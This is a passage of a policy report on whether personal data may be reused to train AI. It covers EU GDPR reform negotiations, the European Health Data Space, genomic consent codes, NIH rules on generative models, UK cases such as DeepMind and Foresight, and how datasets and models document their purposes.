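The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, responded with a joint opinion in February 2026. Their summary, the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, objects most strongly to the proposed definition of personal data. The regulators did not consider a specific article on AI training necessary, because controllers can already rely on legitimate interests in some cases. They supported a harmonised notion of scientific research and "other related changes". Their response to the research provisions is surprisingly mild, given how much could escape the compatibility test through them, although the regulators may have expected their own stricter criteria to guide interpretation.

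Two members of the European Parliament, the Finnish conservative Aura Salla and the Estonian social democrat Marina Kaljurand, share responsibility for the file. Their joint draft report of June 2026 left the Commission's definition of research largely unchanged. According to Wyber's *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (2026), the two have since tabled opposing versions. Salla's follows the OECD's template for research and development, while Kaljurand's deletes the sentence on commercial interests and limits research to autonomous work in the public interest.

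Members also disagree about whether building AI is research. The Commission's definition of research doesn't mention AI. Several amendments would confirm that developing, training, testing and validating AI systems can be research if the general conditions are met. Others, from far-left and far-right parties, would exclude developing, training or optimising AI. Some members would delete the definition because research carries lighter obligations, which a definition might extend to more companies.

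Wyber, whose organisation represents researchers, universities and libraries, objects that excluding AI conflicts with the Commission's campaign to recruit AI researchers to Europe. He also argues that deletion would leave courts and regulators to draw the line case by case, so researchers would face the same uncertainty they do now.

Explicitly including AI would affect purpose limitation more than anything else in the package. Together with the Commission's change to Article 5(1)(b), it would let a company that met the general conditions train on data it had collected for something else without comparing the old and new purposes. Under Kaljurand's version, a university could still skip that comparison, but a company developing a commercial chatbot would have to make it.

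### How the Council changed its mind

The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, was hostile to the AI provisions for months. Its first draft, in February 2026, appeared to drop the definition of scientific research and the new definition of personal data, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups. By the second draft, on 15 April, the member states explicitly opposed Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. If this position had lasted, a company training on its own customers' data would have faced the same rules as before.

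That did not last, and by September a leaked text prepared under the Irish presidency of the Council contained a new Article 88bis on AI. In *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), the European teachers' union federation ETUCE urged governments to reject it on behalf of students and educators. Supporters of a specific provision made an economic argument. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore argued that without explicit recognition in the GDPR, businesses and investors face a regulatory risk that foreign competitors don't, and that companies have delayed or restricted some AI features in Europe for this reason. The newspaper conceded that the clarification might not be essential, which was also the regulators' view.

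The Council agreed its negotiating position, which includes Article 88bis, on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

According to *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, the article lets controllers process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. They must still weigh those interests against the interests of the people whose data they use, because that legal basis requires it. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. Training data may contain sensitive data only incidentally and as a residue. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

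A less conspicuous change may matter more for purpose limitation. The Council kept the wording of the definition of personal data, as White reported, but a new Article 25a brings back part of what the Commission wanted. Pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, would not count as personal for a third party who can't identify the people behind the codes. If the water company gave a language-technology firm coded transcripts of its calls, and the firm had no means of working out who the callers were, purpose limitation would not apply to the firm. The only check left would be the water company's own, when it handed over the transcripts.

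### Objections to Article 88bis

The strongest criticism came two days after the vote, in *AI* (2026), a statement by noyb, the privacy group chaired by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems. noyb reads the text as an automatic presumption that a company using or training AI has an overriding legitimate interest. On that reading, companies could use everything they have collected over decades, including data on people who were never their customers. The group also says the listed safeguards add nothing, because Article 21 and the general duty to take protective measures would apply anyway. Schrems called the plan "a digital expropriation of Europeans". He expects the benefits to go mainly to large American companies, which hold the most data.

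KIberblick and noyb contradict each other on the weighing of interests, and KIberblick's reading seems the better one. An article that refers to Article 6(1)(f) brings in that provision's conditions, including the balancing of interests. noyb's own point about the safeguards also supports KIberblick's reading, because if the rest of the GDPR continues to apply without a mention, so do the balancing requirement and the compatibility test. On this reading, Facebook posts from 2009 are no more compatible with AI training under Article 88bis than they are today. But noyb is right to worry about practice, because regulators and courts will find it harder to rule against a developer once the legislature has named AI training as an interest worth pursuing. The Cologne judges had already accepted the aim without that endorsement.

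According to noyb's statement, Germany supported the text, but Rudl lists it among the countries that voted against. KIberblick reports that the German government's main objection was that the text protects trade secrets too weakly, so its vote is poor evidence of its views on AI training.

The Irish presidency defended the position as simplification. Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister of state for European affairs, said the package would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" while keeping established policy goals, as White reports. But *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) describes a survey in which 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Ireland's financial sector opposed letting organisations develop and operate AI with personal data without first obtaining consent. The sample is small and comes from one industry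 in one country, but the respondents' employers would gain from looser rules.

None of the package's data protection provisions are law yet. The Council can start negotiating with the Parliament and the Commission once the Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027.

Meanwhile, regulators are applying the GDPR as it stands. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which supervises many of the largest technology companies for the whole EU, issued its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026). Several companies had planned to train models on material from private messages that their AI agents accessed while working for users. The DPC told them this does not comply with the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. A user who lets an agent into her inbox to find a train ticket has a specific purpose in mind, and the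 friends who wrote to her may not know the agent exists. The DPC objected to the intrusion into private life and did not mention the compatibility test, which the plan would probably have failed.

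## How do health-research rules control secondary use, and do they work?

Under the GDPR, an organisation that wants to reuse data usually decides for itself whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one, and nobody else reviews the decision unless someone complains. Health research has stricter rules for secondary use, which means using care records for purposes such as research, policy and training algorithms. Researchers often need approval from an official or a committee before they can see any data. If checking purposes in advance can catch bad reuse, it should do so here.

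### One application under the European Health Data Space

In 2025 the European Union adopted Regulation (EU) 2025/327, which creates the European Health Data Space (EHDS). Its general provisions apply from 26 March 2027, and other obligations follow in March 2029 and March 2031, according to BDO's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)* (2025). The chapter on secondary use applies from 2029 for most data, and from 2031 for genetic data, clinical-trial data, research cohorts and a few other kinds. The system is therefore untested, but the text is detailed enough to trace how a hypothetical application would proceed.

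A company in Lyon wants to use records from several Portuguese hospitals to train a model that predicts which people with diabetes will develop foot ulcers. It starts with a public catalogue. Under Article 77, each country's health data access body, which decides on applications, must describe the available datasets in a standard machine-readable form, including their source, scope, main characteristics and conditions of access. The hospitals can't simply decline to take part. Article 51 lists 17 categories of data that holders must make available, from patient records to data from wellness apps and biobanks, and Article 50 exempts only individual researchers and very small firms, unless national law includes them.

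Under Article 78, datasets in the catalogue must carry a quality and utility label if they were collected with public funding, and may carry one otherwise. The label describes the data's completeness and accuracy, the period and population covered, how representative the sample is, and how long the average person appears in the dataset. That last figure matters to the Lyon company because foot ulcers can take years to develop. If the average patient appears for only 14 months, the data will include many people who seem to have avoided an ulcer only because their records stop. The label is the part of the EHDS most likely to reveal that a model will fail, but the hospitals write it themselves, and the access body assesses it only when it has reason to think it might be inaccurate.

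The company then needs a permitted purpose. Article 53 allows access for public health, policymaking, official statistics, teaching, scientific research and the improvement of care, and reserves the first three for public bodies. It counts "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms" as scientific research if the research contributes to public health or to the quality and safety of care, and aims to benefit people such as patients and health professionals. A company that sells its model can meet this condition. It would have more trouble meeting the EDPB's draft criteria for the GDPR's research presumption, which also cover independence and verifiable results.

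Article 54 forbids using the data to make decisions that harm the people described, to choose whom to hire, to refuse or reprice insurance or credit, to advertise, or to develop harmful products such as tobacco. So the Lyon company could not score the Portuguese patients for an insurer. It is less clear whether the article would stop an insurer from buying the finished model and running it on information supplied by its own customers, because the prohibitions concern the data that the company obtained under its permit.

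Under Article 67, the company's application covers its purpose, the expected benefit, the data it needs, who will handle them and its safeguards. The access body then decides under Article 68 whether the purpose is on the list, whether the company needs all the data it asks for, and whether it has the skills and protections to handle them. In non-binding guidance, TEHDAS2, a European project preparing for the new system, advises access bodies to check eligibility under Article 53, screen for risks under Article 54 and then decide on proportionate safeguards.

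The access body normally has three months to decide on an application and can take three more. A successful applicant receives a data permit stating which data it may use, for what purpose and for how long, up to ten years with one possible extension. The hospitals normally have another three months to deliver the data, and the access body has two months to prepare it. An application could take about eight months without extensions.

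Article 73 requires the company to work with the records in a secure processing environment, a closed computer system that logs what users do and lets them take out only non-personal results. The company never receives a copy of the records, but it can take out results such as a table of ulcer rates by age group. It can take out a trained model only if nobody could recover personal data from it, which may be hard to prove for a large model. Breaking the rules on forbidden uses or extraction can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

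Article 71 lets patients opt out of secondary use at any time, without giving a reason, and change their minds later. An opt-out applies only to permits issued afterwards, so if a patient opts out a week after a company gets a permit to train a model, her records stay in the training data. A country may also pass a law that lets public bodies use opted-out records for certain public-interest purposes.

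The EHDS applies the same list of acceptable purposes to every dataset, so nobody compares the company's purpose with the reason the hospitals collected the data. An access body could refuse the insurer and approve the ulcer model without asking whether doctors in the hospitals record ulcers consistently, although a diligent official could ask under the requirement that the data be adequate for the purpose.

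### Consent as a code

Much genetic research depends on volunteers whose consent forms differ. One volunteer may have agreed to any medical research and another only to research on her own disease. A data access committee, usually made up of scientists, lawyers and administrators, compares each new request with the original form. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international standards body, has tried to make the comparison faster with the Data Use Ontology (DUO), a shared set of codes for permitted uses. *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* reports that the alliance approved DUO as a standard in 2019, and that by November 2021 repositories and projects on at least five continents were using it. Curators store the codes with the data, so researchers can search for datasets that allow their kind of study before applying for access.

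Suppose that a hospital in Leeds holds DNA from volunteers who agreed to research on breast cancer and nothing else. The curator attaches the code for disease-specific research and a code for breast cancer from a standard list of diseases. Two requests arrive:

- A geneticist wants to study breast cancer in men. The disease list places male breast cancer under breast cancer, so her purpose lies within the consent and the codes match.
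- A company wants to train a model on tumours of every kind. Cancer in general is a broader category than breast cancer, so the codes don't match, even though the company would use the same DNA and might well help patients with breast cancer.

The categories are ordered by breadth, and a request matches a dataset only if the consent covers everything requested. A developer who wants to train a general-purpose model will therefore match only the datasets with the most permissive terms.

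The Broad Institute, a genomics research centre in Massachusetts, built DUOS, a software platform that uses these codes. According to *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management*, the platform tags every new dataset, researchers choose the terms that describe their request, and a reasoning algorithm then tries to reach the decision that a human committee would reach, though people still run the committees.

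Cabili, Lawson and colleagues (2021) tested the system in *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight*. They were able to translate the consent restrictions on 118 of 123 datasets (96%) in the Broad Institute's repository into DUO codes, along with all 52 research proposals they examined. The software's decisions matched the committee's manual decisions in every case. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the proposals were a random sample of all requests, perfect agreement on 52 would be compatible with a true disagreement rate above 5%. The tool's developers also ran the test, on data from their own institution.

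The test measured whether software can reproduce a committee's reading of a consent form. A committee can read the form correctly and still send out unsuitable data, and the software will give the same result. In the Leeds example, the geneticist's request would match even if all the volunteers were women.

Committee members seem to value the software at least as much for its records as for its speed. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* reports a worldwide survey in which 86% saw record keeping and auditability as a benefit of software, 71% cited consistency, and 63% cited shorter processing times. Those records would help an auditor find out, years later, which projects had used a dataset and for what stated purposes.

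### What the NIH decided about trained models

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, keeps human genomic data in repositories that only approved researchers may use, each for a project described in an access request. In March 2025 it published *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, a notice on models that produce new text, images or genetic sequences. The notice summarises two rules. Researchers must not share controlled-access data or "data derivatives" with unauthorised users, including public AI tools. They also must not share generative models trained on those data, or the models' parameters, the numbers learned in training.

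In practice, the notice treats a trained generative model much like a derivative of the data. The National Cancer Institute's *Important Reminders About the Use of AI and Protecting Human Genomic Data* is more explicit, covering the sharing, retention and training of such models under the rule on distributing data and derivatives. WashU's *NIH Guidance on Genomic Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary for researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, adds that they need NIH approval before training any generative model on the data.

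A laboratory that trains a model to generate realistic artificial genomes therefore can't post it online for others to download, as many AI researchers do with their models. It also can't send the model to a colleague in Toronto who isn't named in its access request, or assume that it may keep the model once the approved project ends.

NIH was concerned that a generative model can memorise parts of its training data and reproduce them, so publishing the model might reveal a volunteer's genetic data. In its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), issued two months after the notice, NIH asked scientists how to reduce that risk while still allowing innovation. The ban applies whether or not a particular model leaks data. This makes it easy to apply, but it also prevents scientists outside the project from running the model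 to check its results. In December 2025 NIH proposed broader revisions to its genomic data policy and asked for comments.

The notice does limit repurposing, though mostly as a side effect, because a model that must stay within the approved project can't easily be put to a second use. But the notice covers generative models and human genomic data, so it doesn't apply to a hospital's model for reading X-rays.

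### Royal Free and DeepMind

These procedures are useful only if somebody notices when a purpose changes, and Britain's record on this is poor. In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, agreed to give DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind used them to test Streams, an app that alerts doctors to sudden kidney injury. The app used an existing NHS formula, not machine learning. The hospital had collected the records to treat patients, and it argued that testing the app was part of their care, although most of the patients had no kidney problem.

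In April 2016, about five months after the transfers began, New Scientist published the agreement and showed how much data it covered. The ICO, the UK regulator, then investigated for a year and concluded in July 2017 that the deal "failed to comply with data protection law", as The Verge's *Google’s DeepMind and UK hospitals made illegal deal for health data* reported. Its ruling concerned what patients knew and could expect, and did not address whether the alerts were right. The ICO didn't fine the trust but asked it to change how it handled such projects. By then the parties had replaced the 2015 agreement.

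### UK Biobank

UK Biobank is a research charity that holds genetic, lifestyle and medical data on about 500,000 volunteers, who agreed to wide use of their data for health research. It initially told the public that insurance companies would not get access. In November 2023 the Observer, a British newspaper, reported that UK Biobank had shared data several times between 2020 and 2023 with firms that serve the insurance industry, for projects such as tools to predict a person's risk of chronic disease. UK Biobank replied that its promise covered only information that could identify participants, and that it had shared only de-identified data for health research.

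UK Biobank maintains that it kept its promise, but a volunteer could fairly have understood that promise as limiting what her data would be used for. Removing her name doesn't stop an insurer from using the data to learn how to set prices for people like her. The charity had approved these projects through its own access procedure, so that procedure could not have exposed them. A newspaper reported them up to three years after the first one. The EHDS would treat the same request differently because Article 54 forbids discriminatory decisions about groups as well as individuals.

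A different failure came to light in April 2026, when UK Biobank found its participants' data for sale on a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. Chief executive Rory Collins said the charity had made the data available to researchers at three academic institutions, and that the listings broke their contracts. He also said Alibaba had removed the listings before any sales, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*. At least one of the datasets covered all 500,000 volunteers, according to Civil Society's *Research charity refers itself to ICO* (2026). UK Biobank suspended the institutions and referred itself to the regulator.

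It also suspended everyone else's access while it limited the size of files that users could take off its platform, DW reported. Until then, a researcher who signed a contract to use the data for one project could download a copy and use it for other purposes, risking a penalty if caught. A purpose limit written into a contract depends on the honesty of everyone who holds a copy, much more than a secure environment like the one in the EHDS does.

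### Foresight

NHS England, which runs the health service in England, had such an environment, but the purpose still changed. During the pandemic it collected coded records from general practitioners (GPs) under legal directions that allowed their use only for Covid-19. UK LLC, another project that uses the same records, publishes this limit for its researchers and checks that they comply. Its page *NHS England dataset restrictions* says "Research must be related to COVID-19".

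Foresight is a generative model that predicts the next event in a patient's history, such as a diagnosis or a hospital admission, much as a language model predicts the next word in a sentence. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it inside the secure environment. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the training data came from 57 million people and included over 10 billion events of more than 40,000 types, from November 2018 to December 2023. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power but could not see the data or the model.

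The researchers knew about the limit. In a talk in *UK AI 2025*, Ellershaw (2025) marked the data as available for Covid-19 research only. The same slides described a model that can "predict the likelihood of any outcome in the model's vocabulary". Predicting heart attacks can count as Covid research if somebody uses the model to study heart attacks after infection. But training works the same way whatever the eventual use, and the finished model can be used for questions other than the one that justified it. The case study listed expansion beyond Covid-related research among the team's next steps.

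NHS England and the universities announced Foresight in May 2025. That month the joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners wrote to NHS England to question whether the project was lawful, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. GPs are the controllers of their patients' records, but their representatives told the medical magazine Pulse that they hadn't known about the training, which they found out about only after the project was announced. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reported in June that NHS England had agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer carried out a review.

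NHS England's case study says that Foresight went through rigorous approval, with members of the public involved. But medConfidential (2025), which campaigns for the confidentiality of NHS records, said in a complaint to the ICO that July that the project began in 2023 and relied on a single line in a 2020 register of approved data uses, and that this line did not describe it. If that is right, officials checked the purpose once, for a broad programme of Covid research, and nobody outside the programme checked the model.

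According to *The Adolescent Health Study*, an angry medConfidential piece about a different project, the regulator, the ICO, found that NHS England was the controller and accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a Covid project. medConfidential disputes the reasoning because NHS England had itself relied on the researchers' assurances. The source is partisan, but little else is public. In September 2025, the ICO released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight in response to an information request.

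There is better evidence that an outside review would have made a difference. After the pause, eight other projects under the same programme went to NHS England's independent advisory group on data, and most needed improvements to their applications, according to medConfidential. The group asked for careful review of any later changes to the projects and said published results "would need to flow from COVID-19 purposes". It also wanted NHS England to make sure each application was open about any models the researchers planned to build.

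Foresight did not go through that review. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) reports that the team had not submitted the project for approval. The project was still paused in November 2026.

Meanwhile the government changed the purpose of the GP records openly. Digital Health's *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* reported the plan and doctors' objections to it in November 2025, and the new directions took effect in February 2026. NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research service* describes the result as "a new purpose" for data that it already collects. The records may now go to approved studies of any disease, but only for participants who have given explicit consent or, if they lack capacity, whose consultee advises that they would have wanted to take part. This change would not cover Foresight, because nobody asked the 57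 million people for their consent.

The doctors could argue about the new directions in advance because ministers had to issue a public legal document. With Foresight, the first outside objection came at least a year after the project started. In the Royal Free and insurance cases, too, the objection came from outsiders who happened to learn of a project the institution had already approved. None of the three objections came from someone whose job was to compare the data's new use with its original purpose.

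### Delay, missing patients and research not done

Researchers complain most often about waiting. The British Heart Foundation says in *National data service ‘will simplify access for researchers’* that scientists who use NHS data can face obstacles and delays, and it welcomes a new government-backed service meant to simplify access. A breach makes the delays worse for people who did nothing wrong, as UK Biobank users found in April 2026. An EHDS application might take eight months, which is a large part of the project for a doctoral student with three years of funding.

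Purpose rules can also make a model less accurate. For years the Covid limit kept GP records out of most other research, so scientists studying heart disease or dementia often relied on hospital files. Andrew Morris, the director of Health Data Research UK, a national research institute, said in its *Linking GP data for consenting research participants is gamechanger* that researchers had "only seen the final chapter of a patient’s illness". The institute points to blood pressure, repeat prescriptions and routine tests, which change long before a patient reaches hospital. A diabetes model trained only on hospital records learns from people whose diabetes went badly, so it will probably overestimate the danger if a GP uses it on a patient with a mild case. NHS England's *GPES Data for Pandemic Planning and Research* also warns of bias in studies that leave out GP records.

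Opt-outs create a similar problem, and its size depends on who opts out. If 5% of a region's patients opt out at random, a model trained on the rest will perform almost as well. But if that 5% includes a third of the patients from one small community that distrusts the health service, the model will have fewer examples from that community to learn from, and the patients who remain may differ from those who left. The EHDS quality label might show that the community is underrepresented, but it can't show what the missing records contained.

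Asking for consent first can distort a dataset much more. UK Biobank invited around 9.2 million people and about 5.5% of them joined. Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017) found that the volunteers were less likely than the general population to smoke, be obese or live in a deprived area, and reported fewer health conditions. Risk estimates based on such people may be too low for everyone else. The 2026 directions on GP records have the same weakness because they provide fuller histories only of people who join studies.

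NHS England made the best argument for Foresight, which was that data on the whole population let the researchers study minority groups and rare diseases that smaller datasets overlook. The claim is plausible, but nobody outside the project has been able to check it. When the project was paused, the team had trained several versions of the model and run a first evaluation inside the secure environment, according to a passage of the researchers' August 2026 preprint that medConfidential quotes. They had not yet asked to export the results.

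The pause therefore stopped the work at the stage where it could have produced evidence about accuracy. medConfidential argues that this was avoidable, because researchers can test a model inside the environment and take out only the findings, such as which patients benefit from a treatment. That would have required approval for the testing and an application that named the diseases the model was meant to predict.

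## Do datasets and models come with a record of what they were made for?

Comparing a new purpose with the original one requires knowing what the original was. A data access committee can look it up in the volunteers' consent form, but a developer who downloads a dataset from a public website has only what its creators chose to write about it.

Researchers often reuse each other's datasets. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) reviews 204 papers from a field that studies data about students in order to improve teaching. The papers used 172 open datasets, 116 of which (67.4%) had already appeared elsewhere. Much of that reuse probably stayed close to the original purpose. The Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset was put to a more distant use, according to *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), which draws on work by the historian Joanna Radin. The dataset describes members of a Native American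 community who took part in health research and saw no significant fall in diabetes or obesity as a result. After it entered a major public repository, programmers used it thousands of times as a practice exercise for classification software. A company that trained a diabetes predictor on the data for patients in Norway would need to know this history, though it matters little to a student who only wants to compare two algorithms.

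### Forms with a space for the purpose

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows an idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet giving its test results and recommended uses. The paper proposes a similar sheet for datasets, with questions covering each stage from the reason for making one to its later maintenance. The first is "For what purpose was the dataset created?" A later section covers how people have already used the data, what other uses are possible, and whether there are tasks for which nobody should use them. The wording discourages yes-or-no answers, and the paper recommends that creators read all the questions before collecting any data.

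The water company could fill in a datasheet for its recordings, stating why it recorded the calls, what it told callers, and that some callers mention illnesses. Those facts would cover much of the compatibility test. The company would also have to say whether the recordings are a representative sample, which the test doesn't cover, and so consider which accents are missing. Gebru and colleagues included this question because they were worried about performance as well as rights, and they warned that a model is unlikely to work well in a setting that doesn't match its training data.

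Product teams at two large American technology companies tended to avoid the section on legal and ethical considerations in an early version of the datasheet. On the advice of outside counsel, Gebru and colleagues removed the questions about compliance with regulations and added factual ones, such as what exactly people consented to. A completed datasheet therefore supplies facts that somebody else can use to make a legal assessment. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that dataset creators can't foresee every use. Researchers have also tested by experiment whether engineers act on what they read in a datasheet.

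Researchers at Google followed in 2019 with model cards, which serve the same purpose for trained models. The developer describes how it trained and tested the model, the model's intended and out-of-scope uses, and its known limitations. Hugging Face, the most popular website for sharing models, displays the card on the model's page. The seed company could have learned from such a card that nobody had tested the potato grader on diseased tubers.

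Datasheets and cards are mostly prose, which software can't easily search or compare. *Croissant* (2024) describes a machine-readable format built on Schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to label their contents for search engines. A Croissant file gives a dataset's name, description and version, lists its files and describes how they are organised, so common training tools can load the data directly. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) extends the format to cover the kind of information found in a datasheet, including intended uses and known limitations.

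Croissant makes a stated purpose easier to find, but it is still hard to compare that purpose with a new one. Software can match the consent codes in genetics repositories because they run from broad to narrow. A person or a language model has to interpret an intended use written as free text. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because they wanted creators to think about the answers.

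### How well people fill them in

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest detailed study of model cards. It covers 74,970 model repositories that were on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Fewer than half (32,111) had a card, but those accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used software to search each card for keywords that mark the standard sections.

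About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% one on evaluation. Among the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39% covered limitations. Where a card had a section on uses, developers described the task the model was built for in 58.2% of cases and mentioned misuse or uses outside its scope in 8.1%. People are much more willing to write what a model is for than what it can't do, and the second is what would have helped the seed company.

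Liang and colleagues checked whether each section existed, so their figures don't measure whether it was accurate or useful. They also found that the share of cards with a given section was falling over time, except for the training and environmental impact sections. Software had generated about 85% of the environmental sections. Software can measure the electricity a training run uses, but it can't determine why somebody wanted the model.

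A Hugging Face employee needed only about 40 minutes each to write detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The models' weekly downloads then rose moderately compared with those of a control group. But an outsider can record a model's purpose only if the developer has mentioned it somewhere.

More models now have cards. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67% of models on Hugging Face had one by August 2025, or about 1.25 million. The cards averaged 436 words, compared with 191 in the earlier study, but half had fewer than about 238.

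The contents of the documentation have improved less. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) scored 97,940 automatically generated inventories of Hugging Face models that other people had reused. Model-card documentation was the weakest of five categories, with an average completeness of 19.5%. The method counts only what software can extract, so it will miss a purpose stated in an unusual place, as would a developer using automated tools to choose a model. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models that found disclosed training datasets for only 14%.

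The result in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) is more encouraging, as roughly 60% of 100 model cards covered out-of-scope uses. The sample is tiny and mixes types and sizes of model, so it can't show that documentation has improved for the millions of other models. The 60% also includes cards that only mention out-of-scope uses without giving detail.

Model cards tend to become shorter and more standardised as people adapt one model into another, according to evidence cited in *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025). Of the 5,027 software engineering models the paper catalogues, only 5.55% had reported evaluation results. Fine-tuned models are probably furthest from their original purpose, so their users need the most documentation, but they often get less than other users.

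*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that dataset documentation was most complete on uses, followed by motivation, and least complete on collection and processing. Someone looking for the purpose of a public dataset therefore has a fair chance of finding it, but is less likely to learn who collected the data, from whom, or what the creators removed. Those details would help them judge whether the data suit a new task.

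### What the AI Act requires for high-risk systems

Of the rules discussed here, only Article 10 of the EU's AI Act specifically requires developers to keep track of why their training data was first collected. It applies to providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market, and only if the system is "high-risk". High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and some built into regulated products.

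Under Article 10(2)(b), the provider's data management must cover how the data were collected, where they came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of the collection. Other paragraphs, which concern performance, require the data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and to reflect the particular setting where people will use the system, as far as its intended purpose requires. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies for the system.

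A company that trains a hiring tool on old staff appraisals would have to record that managers wrote them to decide on bonuses, and consider whether the appraisals represent the people who will apply for jobs. Article 10 doesn't require the company to compare the two purposes, which is a matter for the GDPR, but it puts the information needed for that comparison in one place. The Act's list of technical documentation includes "datasheets" describing the training data and their provenance. Regulators can ask for this documentation, but the public generally can't see it.

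These high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary technical standards and guidelines first. The amendment also widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so providers will have more freedom to reuse sensitive data for this purpose, which serves accuracy.

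### What developers of general-purpose models disclose

Large developers have voluntarily disclosed little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers scored each company independently, and the companies could then contest the results. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. That fall is hard to interpret because the 2025 edition replaced or changed all but nine of the indicators and made several of them stricter.

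The companies met an average of 31% of the indicators on how they acquired their data and 15% of those on the data's properties, such as size, languages and subject areas. Eight companies met none of the second group. IBM met every indicator in both groups, so disclosure is technically possible, although IBM doesn't face the same commercial pressures as a company with a popular chatbot. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure. Companies that release their models for download are often no more open about the data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

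All 13 companies published lists of permitted and prohibited uses. These lists mostly reflect what the company wants to forbid, though a customer might read them as a statement of what the model is good at. A use can be permitted even if nobody has tested the model for it. None of the companies disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the test data, which matters for judging their test results.

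Since 2 August 2025, providers that put a new general-purpose model on the EU market have had to publish a summary of its training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). They give the rough amount of text, images, audio and video, and describe the languages. They name the large public datasets they used and list the web domains that contributed most, usually the top 10%. They also state whether they trained on their users' data or on the output of other AI models. For data licensed commercially from rightsholders, they need only disclose that it exists and its type, such as text or images.

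The only purpose the provider explains on the form is that of its crawler, the program that does the scraping. The form has no field for why anyone wrote or collected the material. If the beekeeper's forum were large enough, its domain name would appear on the list, but a reader could only guess that members post there to help each other.

The Commission designed the summary mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. It also hopes that companies building on a model will use the summary to judge how diverse the training data are. The most useful field for this covers regional and demographic characteristics, but providers fill it in only where the information is relevant and readily available.

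Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for public summaries of training content in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found four from smaller providers, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They divided the form into 242 items, weighted them by importance and graded each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights.

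The summary for Bielik, a Polish language model, came closest to recording a purpose. SpeakLeash, the project that made the model, used an optional comments field to describe the dataset's purposes and its regional and linguistic characteristics, including its focus on Polish and EU legal and administrative material. At the other extreme, when asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft answered, "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

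The Commission gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August 2026, and many more summaries have appeared. By early December the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website that continues the same research, listed 80 and had graded 64 of them. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none that the researchers could find, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sora 2. These are some of the grades:

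| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 | Pleias | A | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

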